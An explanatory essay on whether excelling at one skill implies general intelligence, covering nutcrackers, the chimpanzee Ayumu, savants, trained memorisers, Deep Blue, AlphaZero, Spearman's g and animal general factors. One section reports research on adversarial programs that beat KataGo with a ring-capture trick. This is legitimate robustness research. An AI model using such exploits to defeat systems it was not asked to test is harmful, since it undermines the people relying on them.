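The nutcracker's ability extends beyond finding its own seeds. In another of Balda and Kamil's experiments, birds entered a room with 12 holes in a circle. Four holes were open and contained seeds, which the birds ate before leaving. Five minutes later, they returned to find eight holes open, with seeds only in the four new ones. The birds had hidden none of the seeds and had to avoid the places they remembered, the opposite of what they do in the wild. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays still learned faster and made fewer mistakes than the other jays.

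In other spatial tests, nutcrackers have done no better than their relatives, and sometimes worse. Gould-Beierle (2000), in *A comparison of four corvid species in a working and reference memory task*, used a similar room in which some of the locations to remember changed from trial to trial and others stayed the same. Pinyon jays and scrub jays did better than nutcrackers. Gibson and Kamil (2005), in *The fine-grained spatial abilities of three seed-caching corvids*, had birds judge the distance between two landmarks on a screen. Nutcrackers, pinyon jays and scrub jays could all detect a difference of 20 millimetres, but both kinds of jay were more precise than the nutcrackers. Pinyon jays matched nutcrackers at finding buried seeds but were no better than the other jays at Olson's position task.

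Memory for places may therefore be several abilities, and the nutcracker leads in only some of them. None of these results shows that the nutcracker is a better thinker overall than a jay.

### Ayumu and the problem of practice

A chimpanzee called Ayumu is a more famous example of an animal with a superhuman memory. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, a short 2007 report by Inoue and Matsuzawa, describes his test on a touch screen. Five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in random positions for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them. Ayumu then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they covered. Someone guessing would get all five right once in 120 attempts on average.

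The numerals stayed on the screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest time is too brief for the eyes to move around, so the viewer has to take in the numerals at a glance. Nine university students did worse as the time got shorter, but Ayumu did not. At 210 milliseconds he was right about 79% of the time, and no student scored close to that, but at 650 milliseconds he did not do significantly better than they did. His mother, Ai, the only other chimpanzee in this comparison, did worse than the average student. The result therefore came from one exceptional young chimpanzee, though Inoue and Matsuzawa drew a conclusion about young chimpanzees in general.

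Ayumu also had far more practice than the students. He began learning the order of the numerals when he was four, and later did a version of the task in which he could look at them for as long as he liked. In the timed test, each chimpanzee did ten sessions of 50 trials, while each student did one. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice at the task.

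In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins explains why he withdrew his blog post about Ayumu's superiority. He quotes a 2010 letter to *Science* by the psychologists Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson, who made the same complaint about practice. Two students they trained beat Ayumu by a substantial margin. *The Chimp Challenge* tested people on an online version of the task and also found that they could do better than the 2007 results suggested.

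These replies remove most of the support for the claim that Ayumu's memory was superhuman. Two practised volunteers are enough to do this, because a superhuman memory would have to beat the best human ones. Chimpanzees may still have some advantage. In a later report, chimpanzees got eight numerals right 80% of the time at 210 milliseconds, and people who kept up with Ayumu on five might not do so on eight. Chimpanzees may also need less practice than people to reach a given score, which would be a different kind of advantage.

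Comparisons between species should at least give both sides the same training, or train both until neither is improving. Even then, their earlier experience would differ in ways a researcher can't easily make up for. The students had used numerals since childhood, whereas Ayumu had to learn them from scratch. But he had spent much of his life doing something similar to memorising a screen at a glance, which the students had never needed to do.

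A lead on this task would have been weak evidence of chimpanzee intelligence anyway. According to *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009), the animals that outdid people on briefly shown numerals were worse than people at several other tasks, including imitation and matching information from one sense with information from another. They were also worse at reversing a symbol they had learned, for example going from a colour to its name after learning to go from the name to the colour.

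### Specialised memory or general learning?

Balda and Kamil explain the nutcracker's memory as an *adaptive specialisation*, an ability that natural selection has improved in one species because it solves a particular problem in how that species lives. A nutcracker that forgets where its seeds are may starve in February, but it probably won't starve from forgetting a colour. If birds differ in place memory and pass those differences on to their young, many generations of hard winters will improve that memory and may leave everything else unchanged. The same process gave the nutcracker a long, sharp bill for opening cones and a pouch under its tongue that holds up to 95 seeds.

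Some of the support comes from the hippocampus, a brain region that both birds and mammals use to remember places. Around 1989, two research groups reported that it is larger, relative to the rest of the brain, in birds that store food than in related birds that don't. Some later comparisons found no clear link, so size alone is weak evidence. Experiments on the region's function are more informative. Damage to a bird's hippocampus harms its memory for locations but not for colours, so it is at least possible for selection to improve one without the other.

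Wild mountain chickadees are small birds that store food for the winter in the mountains of western North America. Vladimir Pravosudov and colleagues at the University of Nevada, Reno, fit them with electronic tags and put out groups of feeders. Each bird can open only one feeder in each group. The researchers have found that birds that try fewer wrong feeders before going to the right one tend to live longer. We would expect this if selection favours a good memory for places, although good health might explain both the faster learning and the longer life.

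The psychologist Euan Macphail was the best-known critic of this way of thinking. In the 1980s, he argued that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence between non-human vertebrate species. He thought they all learned by much the same general processes, such as associating one event with another. One species might do worse than another on a test because it was less hungry, saw the screen less clearly or was more afraid of the apparatus. The dispute over Ayumu shows how easily factors other than ability can affect a comparison. Macphail and the biologist Johan Bolhuis later applied the same criticism to the supposedly special memory of food-storing birds.

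Olson's experiment answers much of this, because hunger or fear should have affected both tasks and so can't easily explain why nutcrackers excelled at only one. A defender of Macphail could still say that nutcrackers pay more attention to where things are than to what colour they are, and so take in positions better in the first place without having a better memory for them. *A comparative study of geometric rule learning by nutcrackers* (Jones, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2002) provides some further support for general learning processes. Nutcrackers, pigeons and jackdaws (crows that don't bury seeds) all learned to search halfway between two landmarks. The nutcrackers searched more accurately, but the species differed only in degree.

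The disagreement matters a great deal for understanding how memory evolved, but much less for judging what one superior ability implies. Whether nutcrackers remember positions better or only notice them more, they did far better than the jays on one task and had no detectable lead on another that was nearly identical. An animal's superiority at one task, like a calculator's, therefore doesn't guarantee superiority at others.

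Olson's experiment does not show how often animals excel in one ability but not in others. Balda and Kamil studied nutcrackers because the birds bury so many seeds, and Inoue and Matsuzawa compared Ayumu with the students because he was the best of their young chimpanzees. Researchers who choose animals for one remarkable ability will find more animals with uneven abilities than if they chose at random. Other researchers have tested many animals on a wide range of tasks, and some report signs of a general factor both within and across species.

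## Isolated skill in people and in single-purpose machines

Some people are far better at one kind of thinking than their other abilities would suggest. The best-known examples are people with *savant syndrome*, who have a cognitive or developmental disability and at least one outstanding skill. The skill is usually in music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics or mechanical and spatial tasks, according to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant children with autism*. They often also have an excellent memory, but only for the subject of their skill.

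### Calendar calculation and the savant label

Calendar calculators are people who can name the weekday of a date decades or sometimes centuries away. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* describes how some autistic people pick up this skill by looking at a limited number of calendars, without using an explicit formula. They can also work in reverse, listing the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they can give the weekday of 31 July 1914.

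A century has more than 36,000 dates, but a year can have only 14 possible calendars, because it can start on any of seven weekdays and may or may not be a leap year. A date moves forward by one weekday each year, or by two if a 29 February comes in between. The sequence repeats every 28 years unless a century year without a leap day, such as 1900, interrupts it. Somebody who has absorbed these patterns can answer almost any question about weekdays, but the patterns don't help with anything else.

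Nobody knows how savants acquire their skills. Some theories emphasise attention to detail and a strong interest in rule-governed systems, and others emphasise obsessive practice. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* notes that researchers have very little evidence for choosing between them.

The term "savant syndrome" replaced the offensive "idiot savant", but Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that many autistic people find the newer concept deeply problematic too, because it encourages a stereotype. About half of savants are autistic, but only 10–30% of autistic people have exceptional abilities. The condition does not appear in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Joseph Straus, a music scholar, recommends treating savant skills as part of normal human variation rather than as a medical condition that combines disability with superhuman talent.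 In *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014) list other labels, including "splinter skills", "islets of abilities" and "uneven cognitive profile". They think the variety reflects different assumptions about how such talents relate to intelligence.

Savants can't show how often an outstanding skill goes with weaknesses elsewhere, because the definition requires a disability as well as a skill. Someone with the same gift for dates and a physics degree would not count. The definition also compares the skill with the average population or with the person's other abilities, so a savant need not be superhuman in the strict sense. But savants do show that people can reach a very high level in some domains without the broad ability that usually accompanies it.

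### Eighty digits but only seven letters

When people already have an exceptional skill, it is hard to tell how much of it came from practice and how much from the ability they started with. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, avoided this problem by starting with a student of average memory, known as SF (Steve Faloon, the third author). They tested whether practice could increase his *digit span*, the longest string of digits he could repeat after hearing it once. Most people manage about seven digits, and psychologists have linked memory span to intelligence test scores.

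An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and SF repeated them in order. The next string was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong. After more than 230 hours of practice, his span had grown from 7 digits to 79.

In *Skilled Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1980) explain how SF did it. After each string, he told them what he had been thinking. For the first four days he mostly repeated the digits to himself, as nearly everyone does, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped. SF was a good long-distance runner and had begun to turn groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups don't work as times, so he later added ages and dates. He remembered 896 as a very old man of 89.6, and 1943 as a date near the end of the Second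 World War. After six months, he was coding 95% of the digits in ways like these. He also learned to keep the groups in order using what Chase and Ericsson call a *retrieval structure*, a fixed arrangement in long-term memory with a place for each group.

His memory for random consonants was still about seven letters. He had become about ten times better than normal at a task that looks like a test of general memory, but the improvement did not carry over to a nearly identical task. This was because he could attach digits to familiar running times but could not do the same with letters.

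Others besides SF have learned to recall long strings of digits. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reports that a second runner learned SF's system and reached 68 digits after 286 sessions, compared with SF's best of 82. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes training two people with average memories to recall strings of 80 to 90 digits by turning them into historical dates or concrete nouns.

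SF's training also made his digit span less reliable as evidence of his general ability. At the start, a span of seven fairly indicated an ordinary memory. Two years later, anyone who used digit span to measure intelligence would have thought him a prodigy, although he would have had an ordinary score on the same test with letters.

Chess masters have a similar kind of memory. They can reproduce almost an entire position after seeing it for about five seconds, whereas a novice can place only three or four pieces. When Chase and Herbert Simon showed players randomly arranged pieces, players of every level did badly. The masters had learned to recognise patterns that occur in real games, and random boards contained few of them.

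Another experiment that Chase and Ericsson describe shows how specific such patterns can be. The researchers taught people Go and gomoku, which use the same board and stones but have different aims. They then showed people the same position twice, rotating the board 90 degrees and swapping the colours to disguise the repeat. When people believed the position came from Go, they remembered the stones that mattered in Go almost twice as well as those that mattered in gomoku. When they believed it came from gomoku, the advantage reversed.

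A skill can still help with closely related tasks. Experts at mental arithmetic usually have a digit span two or three times the normal length, because they have to keep track of numbers while they calculate.

### Memory champions and brain training

Competitors in memory contests can memorise shuffled packs of cards and long lists of numbers. In *Routes to Remembering* (2003), Maguire, Valentine and colleagues investigated whether this ability comes from an exceptional mind or from the methods used. They found no exceptional intellectual ability and no structural brain differences in the memorisers. Most used the *method of loci*, in which a person imagines the items at places along a familiar route and recalls them by mentally walking it again.

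This method works for many kinds of list, so it applies more widely than SF's running times. It still doesn't help with a task that requires no memorising, such as judging whether an argument is sound.

*Transfer* is improvement in one domain caused by learning in another. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren in *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016). On average, the lessons were associated with modest gains in mathematics and other subjects. But very few of the studies gave the comparison group another interesting activity, so the gains may have come from the novelty and attention rather than from chess.

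Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme also published a meta-analysis in 2016, of training for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They found that people got better at tasks like the ones they had practised, but found no convincing improvement in reasoning when the comparison group also received some kind of training. Some skills do help with others, as reading helps with learning history, but these results suggest that practising one demanding mental skill seldom makes people more intelligent in general.

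### Why Deep Blue could only play chess

Machines can be much more specialised than any person. A calculator represents a number as a pattern of on-off electrical signals. To add two numbers, its circuits combine the signals column by column and carry a one when necessary, much as children do on paper. The circuits work the same way whether the numbers refer to apples or earthquakes. A person has to work out which sum will answer their question, because the calculator has no part that could do this.

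Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was far more complicated but not much broader. It chose moves by looking ahead. Suppose it can play move A or move B, and that higher scores mean better positions for the computer. After A, the opponent's replies lead to positions worth +6 or −4. After B, they lead to +1 or 0. A good opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the computer, so A is worth −4, B is worth 0, and the computer plays B.

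Deep Blue repeated this reasoning over many moves and replies. According to the Washington Examiner, it could examine 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in the three minutes allowed for an average move. It needed a list of the legal moves and a formula for scoring positions, which its engineers had built around features such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king. It could not have written a poem, because it would have had no list of legal moves and no way to score the result. The engineers could have reused the look-ahead procedure for draughts, but they would have had to supply the new rules and scoring formula themselves.

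Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. If invited to play, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls that it seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979.

In February 1996, Deep Blue won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2 (Scientific American, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*). The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter's reaction: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." An improved Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Experts had misjudged both what chess requires and when computers would be able to beat the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997)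 admits telling his students after the first match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

Hofstadter originally supposed that brilliant chess depended on whatever makes conversation possible. The mistake is easy to make, since everyone he had seen play brilliant chess could also hold a conversation. But his correction may have gone too far. People can't examine millions of positions a second, so they have to find good moves in other ways, such as recognising patterns and making plans. Chess therefore requires thought from a person, although a machine that searches fast enough can play without it. Hofstadter made a compatible point in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, where he says that we learn nothing from Deep Blue's success about how people play.

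Chess also suits machines unusually well because its rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and checkmate is clearly defined. Those features would have been a better guide to what a computer could do than how hard people find the game.

### AlphaZero's three players

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2018, seems like a counterexample because it mastered chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). It started with only the rules of each game and reached a superhuman level by playing against itself.

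AlphaZero learns by repeating a cycle. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. At first, both are useless. A search procedure uses them to look ahead, which corrects some of the network's errors, so the moves it selects are usually better than those the network would choose alone. AlphaZero plays a game against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities better match the moves the search selected and its estimates better match the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better.

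DeepMind used essentially the same procedure for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game. The chess network could not process a Go position, because it accepts an 8 × 8 board and Go uses a 19 × 19 one. It had also learned nothing about surrounding territory. The Go network got no benefit from the chess network's training.

The claim that AlphaZero is superhuman at chess, shogi and Go is true of the learning method, which produced a separate player for each game. Each player is superhuman at its own game and can do almost nothing else. The method is more general than any of the players, but it needs a simulator that follows the exact rules and reports who won, so it could not learn to run a school or console a friend this way.

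### Amateurs against superhuman Go programs

A program can also have serious weaknesses inside its own domain. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by a process like AlphaZero's and plays far better than the best professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs to beat it. These programs played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned whatever tactics beat it.

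The attackers beat KataGo without becoming good at Go. One got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no look-ahead, and the researchers blocked it with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass. They then trained another attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

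KataGo lost 97% of 1,000 games to this attacker while using enough search to be clearly superhuman. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million search steps per move, which can take over an hour. Yet the attacker was so weak that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat it comfortably, as the project's *Human games* page shows.

People could also copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then beat KataGo without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* puts him one level below the top amateur ranking. He also beat one KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. The project's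 website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other strong programs with the same weakness.

KataGo's developers tried to repair it by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but with further training it won 47% of games against the repaired version. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and also tried training KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The table shows how newly trained attackers did. About 64 search steps per move are enough to make KataGo superhuman.

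| Repair | How the attacker won | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | A needless gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | A ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring | 512 | 81% |
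| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |

Tseng and colleagues also built a professional-level Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, to see whether the usual type was the problem. It was vulnerable to the ring attack too. They suspect the cause is learning from self-play. A program that only plays copies of itself gets little practice with these rings because they seldom come up.

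The repairs made attacks harder, and more training might make them impractical. But the defended programs seem to have learned about particular rings without learning the general idea, whereas people find the variations about equally easy to handle.

KataGo is still superhuman at Go judged by its results against human players in ordinary games, but it does not play sensibly in every position that can come up. A single score for Go can hide a part of the game where amateurs do better. Calling a system *superhuman in a domain* is therefore a claim about its average performance, unless someone has looked hard for exceptions.

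Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such failures to the mistakes people make about optical illusions. Those mistakes might look ridiculous to a mind immune to the illusions, but they don't show that we lack general intelligence. The comparison is a fair warning against dismissing KataGo altogether. But a beginner can learn to avoid the ring trap from a short explanation, whereas KataGo kept losing to new versions of it after training on many examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable.

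### Savant systems and Moravec's paradox

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term *savant systems* for AI systems that far exceed people in some abilities and fall well below them in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain that she has chatbots particularly in mind. Learning in one domain may help chatbots in others, but they have struggled with tasks as basic as counting. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be surprised, because developers would have to remove some of a chatbot's strengths to give it a human mix of strengths and weaknesses.

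The name has the same problems as the human label. The comparison is also loose because even a person with very uneven abilities has a much more even profile than a calculator. A calendar savant may have severe difficulties but can usually recognise a face, walk across a room and want food.

Those ordinary abilities are the subject of *Moravec's paradox*. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Deep Blue could later defeat the world chess champion, but one of its makers had to sit at the board and move the pieces. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution, which refined our ancestors' perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years. These abilities feel effortless to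 us even though they require an enormous amount of processing. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and we find it slow and difficult, so we overestimate how hard it is in itself.

The paradox is only a rule of thumb. Computers have become much better at recognising images since 1988, and some systems match or surpass people in certain tests. But the paradox helps explain why Hofstadter's generation chose chess, rather than a task like clearing a table, as a sign of general intelligence.

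In most of these cases, the person or machine performed well by a method that did not depend on the abilities people normally use. SF stored digits as running times in long-term memory, without expanding his short-term memory. The calculator produces answers without understanding the problem, and Deep Blue used billions of calculations in place of most of a grandmaster's judgement. It is harder to say whether savants fit this pattern, because nobody knows what method they use.

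It is much easier to predict the limits of a skill when we know how it is achieved. SF could describe his method, so it was no surprise that he couldn't use it for letters, and Deep Blue's engineers knew from the start that it could only play chess. KataGo had learned its own way of judging positions, which nobody had written down. Go players used the program for about three years before anyone discovered that it could not handle a ring of stones.

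## Why abilities go together in people and animals

In most large groups of people, those who do well on one mental test tend to do better than average on others, even when the tests look quite different. Savants and trained memorisers are exceptions, but one outstanding skill in a person is still some evidence of wider ability, and the evidence is stronger when the skills correlate more closely. Whether the same inference works for an animal or a machine depends on why the skills correlate in people.

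### Spearman's schoolboys

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared the abilities of boys at a preparatory school. He had their examination results in four subjects and a ranking of their musical talent, and he tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. He calculated the correlation between each pair of abilities. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 means they show no tendency to do so, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises.

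| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists call a *positive manifold*. Time spent on Latin leaves less time for the piano, so boys who were good at one could easily have been worse at the other.

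Spearman also noticed that the correlations get smaller along almost every row and down almost every column. This would happen if all six abilities depended on one underlying ability to different degrees. Classics would depend on it most, and so would correlate most strongly with the others. Spearman concluded that different kinds of intellectual activity share a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and that the rest of a boy's score came from something specific to each subject.

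He had tested only 33 boys, and his figures for pitch came from the 22 who took music lessons. But the pattern has held up well. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) cites a survey by the psychologist John Carroll that covered more than 460 sets of human test results and found a general factor throughout.

### How to extract a general factor

The *general factor*, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises these correlations. One common way to find it is principal component analysis. The researcher first puts all the tests on the same scale by converting each score to the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average. (The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. About 2% of people score more than two standard deviations above average.) The researcher then adds up each person's scores, weighting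 the tests so that the total's squared correlation with each test is, on average, as high as possible. This average is the share of the variance in the test scores that the total explains.

In Spearman's data, each boy's total score correlates 0.94 with classics, 0.89 with French, 0.84 with English, 0.80 with maths, 0.74 with pitch and 0.72 with music. The average of the squares is 0.68, so the total accounts for about 68% of the variation in the six sets of scores. That is unusually high, probably because four of the six were school subjects. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share for human test batteries at 40–60%, and Burkart and colleagues put it at around 40%.

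These shares are easier to interpret as correlations. If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component explains *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* of the variance. With ten unrelated tests, it would still explain 10%. For it to explain 40%, the ten tests would need to correlate at about 0.33, and for 60%, at about 0.56.

The general factor partly solves the problem of choosing weights, at least for people. The weights come from the data and depend little on which tests a psychologist picks. Krakauer cites a finding that general factors from separately designed test batteries correlate at more than 0.95. When abilities go together, most reasonable weightings rank people in a similar order. But a squirrel and a calculator have such different abilities that the choice of weights decides which ranks first.

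### Four explanations

Spearman thought that *g* might be a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, a later defender of *g*, suggested that some people's brains process information faster or more efficiently. On either view, a common cause affects performance on every test. If two tests each correlate at 0.71 with that cause and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5.

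Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, argued in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without a common cause. If the mind contained 100 small, independent processes and each test used 50 of them, picked at random, two tests would share about 25, so their scores would correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Someone who did well on both tests would probably be strong in many of the shared processes, but no single quality would make that person good at everything.

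In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and strengthen one another as a child develops. For example, a child who reads well picks up more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Suppose that each of two abilities ends up at its own natural limit plus 0.3 times the final level of the other. A child whose limits are both 10 will reach 14.3 in both. If the first limit is 13 instead, the child will reach 17.6 in the first ability and 15.3 in the second, even though the second limit is still 10. If the two limits vary equally among children and are unrelated, the final levels will still correlate at 0.55.

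Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) resembles Thomson's, but the overlap is mostly in a small group of executive processes, which direct attention and hold information in mind. Most mental tests use these, along with processes specific to words, shapes or numbers. A weak executive process can also ruin an answer by itself, so a child who loses track of the question will get it wrong however many words she knows. Burkart and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.72 between working memory and *g*, as this theory would predict, although a common cause could produce the same result.

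Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric g*, a statistical summary of test scores, from *psychological g*, a real capacity that would make the scores correlate. Thomson, van der Maas, Kovacs and Conway all accept some form of psychometric g but reject psychological g.

The correlations can't show which theory is right, because each theory can produce the same ones. A correlation of 0.5 fits a common cause, two tests that share half their processes, or mutual reinforcement with a strength of 0.27. Principal component analysis uses only the correlations, so it would produce the same general factor in each case. The falling numbers in Spearman's table don't show which theory is right either, because Thomson reproduced that pattern with dice, which had no general factor.

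Spearman saw part of this problem. He wrote that two people's wealth will correlate if they own shares in the same company, but that a correlation can also come from a complicated interaction, like the one people then supposed linked sunspots and the weather. He left the nature of the shared element for later research.

If abilities readily strengthened one another, practice in one would improve others, but chess lessons and working-memory training have had disappointing effects on other abilities. This is only modest evidence against a strong version of mutualism, because a course lasting a few months is a poor test of a theory about the whole of childhood.

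### What one very high score predicts

We can predict one human test score from another without knowing what explains *g*. If two tests correlate at *r*, someone who scores *x* standard deviations above average on the first will, on average, score *r* × *x* standard deviations above average on the second. In Spearman's school, classics and music correlated at 0.63. A boy two standard deviations above average in classics should therefore be about 1.3 standard deviations above average in music, ahead of about 90% of the boys.

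About one person in 32,000 reaches a score four standard deviations above average on a test. The table shows what we can infer from that score about the same person's result on a second test.

| Correlation between the tests | Expected score on the second test | Chance of also exceeding 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 9% |

If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, people who score 4 standard deviations above average on one are expected to score 2 above average on the other. Their scores on the second ability spread around 2 with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), or 0.87. A score of 4 is 2.3 of these smaller standard deviations above 2, and about 1% of these people score at least that high. These calculations assume that scores follow a bell curve even at the extremes, which real scores may not do.

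The 1% chance is more than 300 times the chance for a random person, so the first score is strong evidence of exceptional ability on the second test. But the person probably does not have that ability. We should expect a score of about 2 on the second test, which is excellent but far short of 4.

General superiority requires a lead in practically all domains, which is far less likely. Suppose that eleven tests all correlate with one another at 0.5 because of one common factor. Someone who scores 4 standard deviations above the mean on the first test has about a one in four million chance of exceeding that score on all ten others. The world's best person at one kind of thinking is therefore probably good at most others but very unlikely to be the best at all of them.

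Gregory Lewis made this pattern well known in his essay "Why the tails come apart". Height helps in basketball, but the tallest people are not the best players. A fast serve helps in tennis, but the fastest servers are not usually the best players. On a graph of two correlated abilities, the points form a tilted oval, so the person furthest to the right is fairly high up, but someone else is at the top.

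Spearman found that the best musician in his own school was "far from standing high intellectually". He thought this was consistent with abilities being correlated, because a correlation below 1 implies that there will be exceptions. He also gave a formula for how often they should occur.

The correlations may also be weaker among very able people. Spearman later reported that tests correlated less closely among ordinary children than among children with learning disabilities, a pattern psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Many later studies support it, though the size of the effect varies. Some of the effect may come from the tests, because an easy test can't distinguish between people who get everything right. Choosing only high scorers also tends to lower correlations, because high scorers differ less from one another.

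Specialization can also weaken the correlation between abilities. Spearman noted that correlations between subjects were somewhat lower among Columbia University students than among his schoolboys. He thought this was because university students choose the subjects that suit their plans and decide how hard to work at each. People who are the best in the world at something have usually concentrated on it to an extreme degree. If a correlation of 0.5 in the general population were 0.3 at the top, the chance of a second score above 4 would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600.

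### General factors within animal species

To look for *g* in animals, researchers give several tasks to many members of one species and see whether the same individuals keep doing well. Mice have provided the best evidence because a laboratory can test a lot of them. In a standard battery of five tasks, mice learn, for example, to tell smells apart, find their way through a maze and locate a platform in a pool of water. Burkart and colleagues report that the first factor generally explains 30–40% of the variation in rodents' performance. But one study of 60 mice found no general factor.

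Macphail's objection that animals may differ in fear or motivation rather than intelligence applies here too, since a timid mouse might do badly at everything. To check this, Louis Matzel and colleagues took 21 additional measurements from 43 mice, including running speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. Direct measures of fear and physical ability did not explain the general factor. Mice that explored more tended to score higher, but a drug that reduced anxiety increased exploration without improving performance.

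The evidence from primates is more limited. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) found a general factor across a broad set of tasks in cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, but tested only 22 animals. A study of 30 rhesus macaques found a first factor that explained 48% of the variation in six tasks.

Studies of chimpanzees have produced mixed evidence for a general factor. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, and a single factor did not fit either group. The result for chimpanzees would be more convincing if the tasks had revealed a general factor in the children. William Hopkins and colleagues later gave 13 similar tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor. Its heritability was about 50%, and the results were similar when 86 of the animals repeated the tasks two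 years later.

Researchers have also reported general factors in dogs and several bird species. Song sparrows are an exception, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. The sparrows' results produced two factors, possibly because individual birds did not perform consistently from year to year.

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they called relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. They also warned that the usual methods for extracting a factor can mislead when researchers apply them incorrectly.

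That is closer to the results from mice than it may seem. By the formula given earlier, if six tasks all correlate at 0.185, their first component explains 32% of the variance, so both figures can describe the same data. Small samples inflate the share further, because some tasks will correlate by chance and the first component captures those correlations too. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, lists three earlier animal studies of this kind, each with 15 correlations between tasks. In one of them, 12 of the 15 were below 0.25.

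The average of 0.185 may nevertheless be too low, because animals are inconsistent even on a single task. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, by Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, reports average repeatability of between 0.15 and 0.28, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent differences between individuals. If a bird's score on one memory test barely predicts its score on the next, it can't closely predict the bird's score on a test of another ability, even if the two abilities are closely related.

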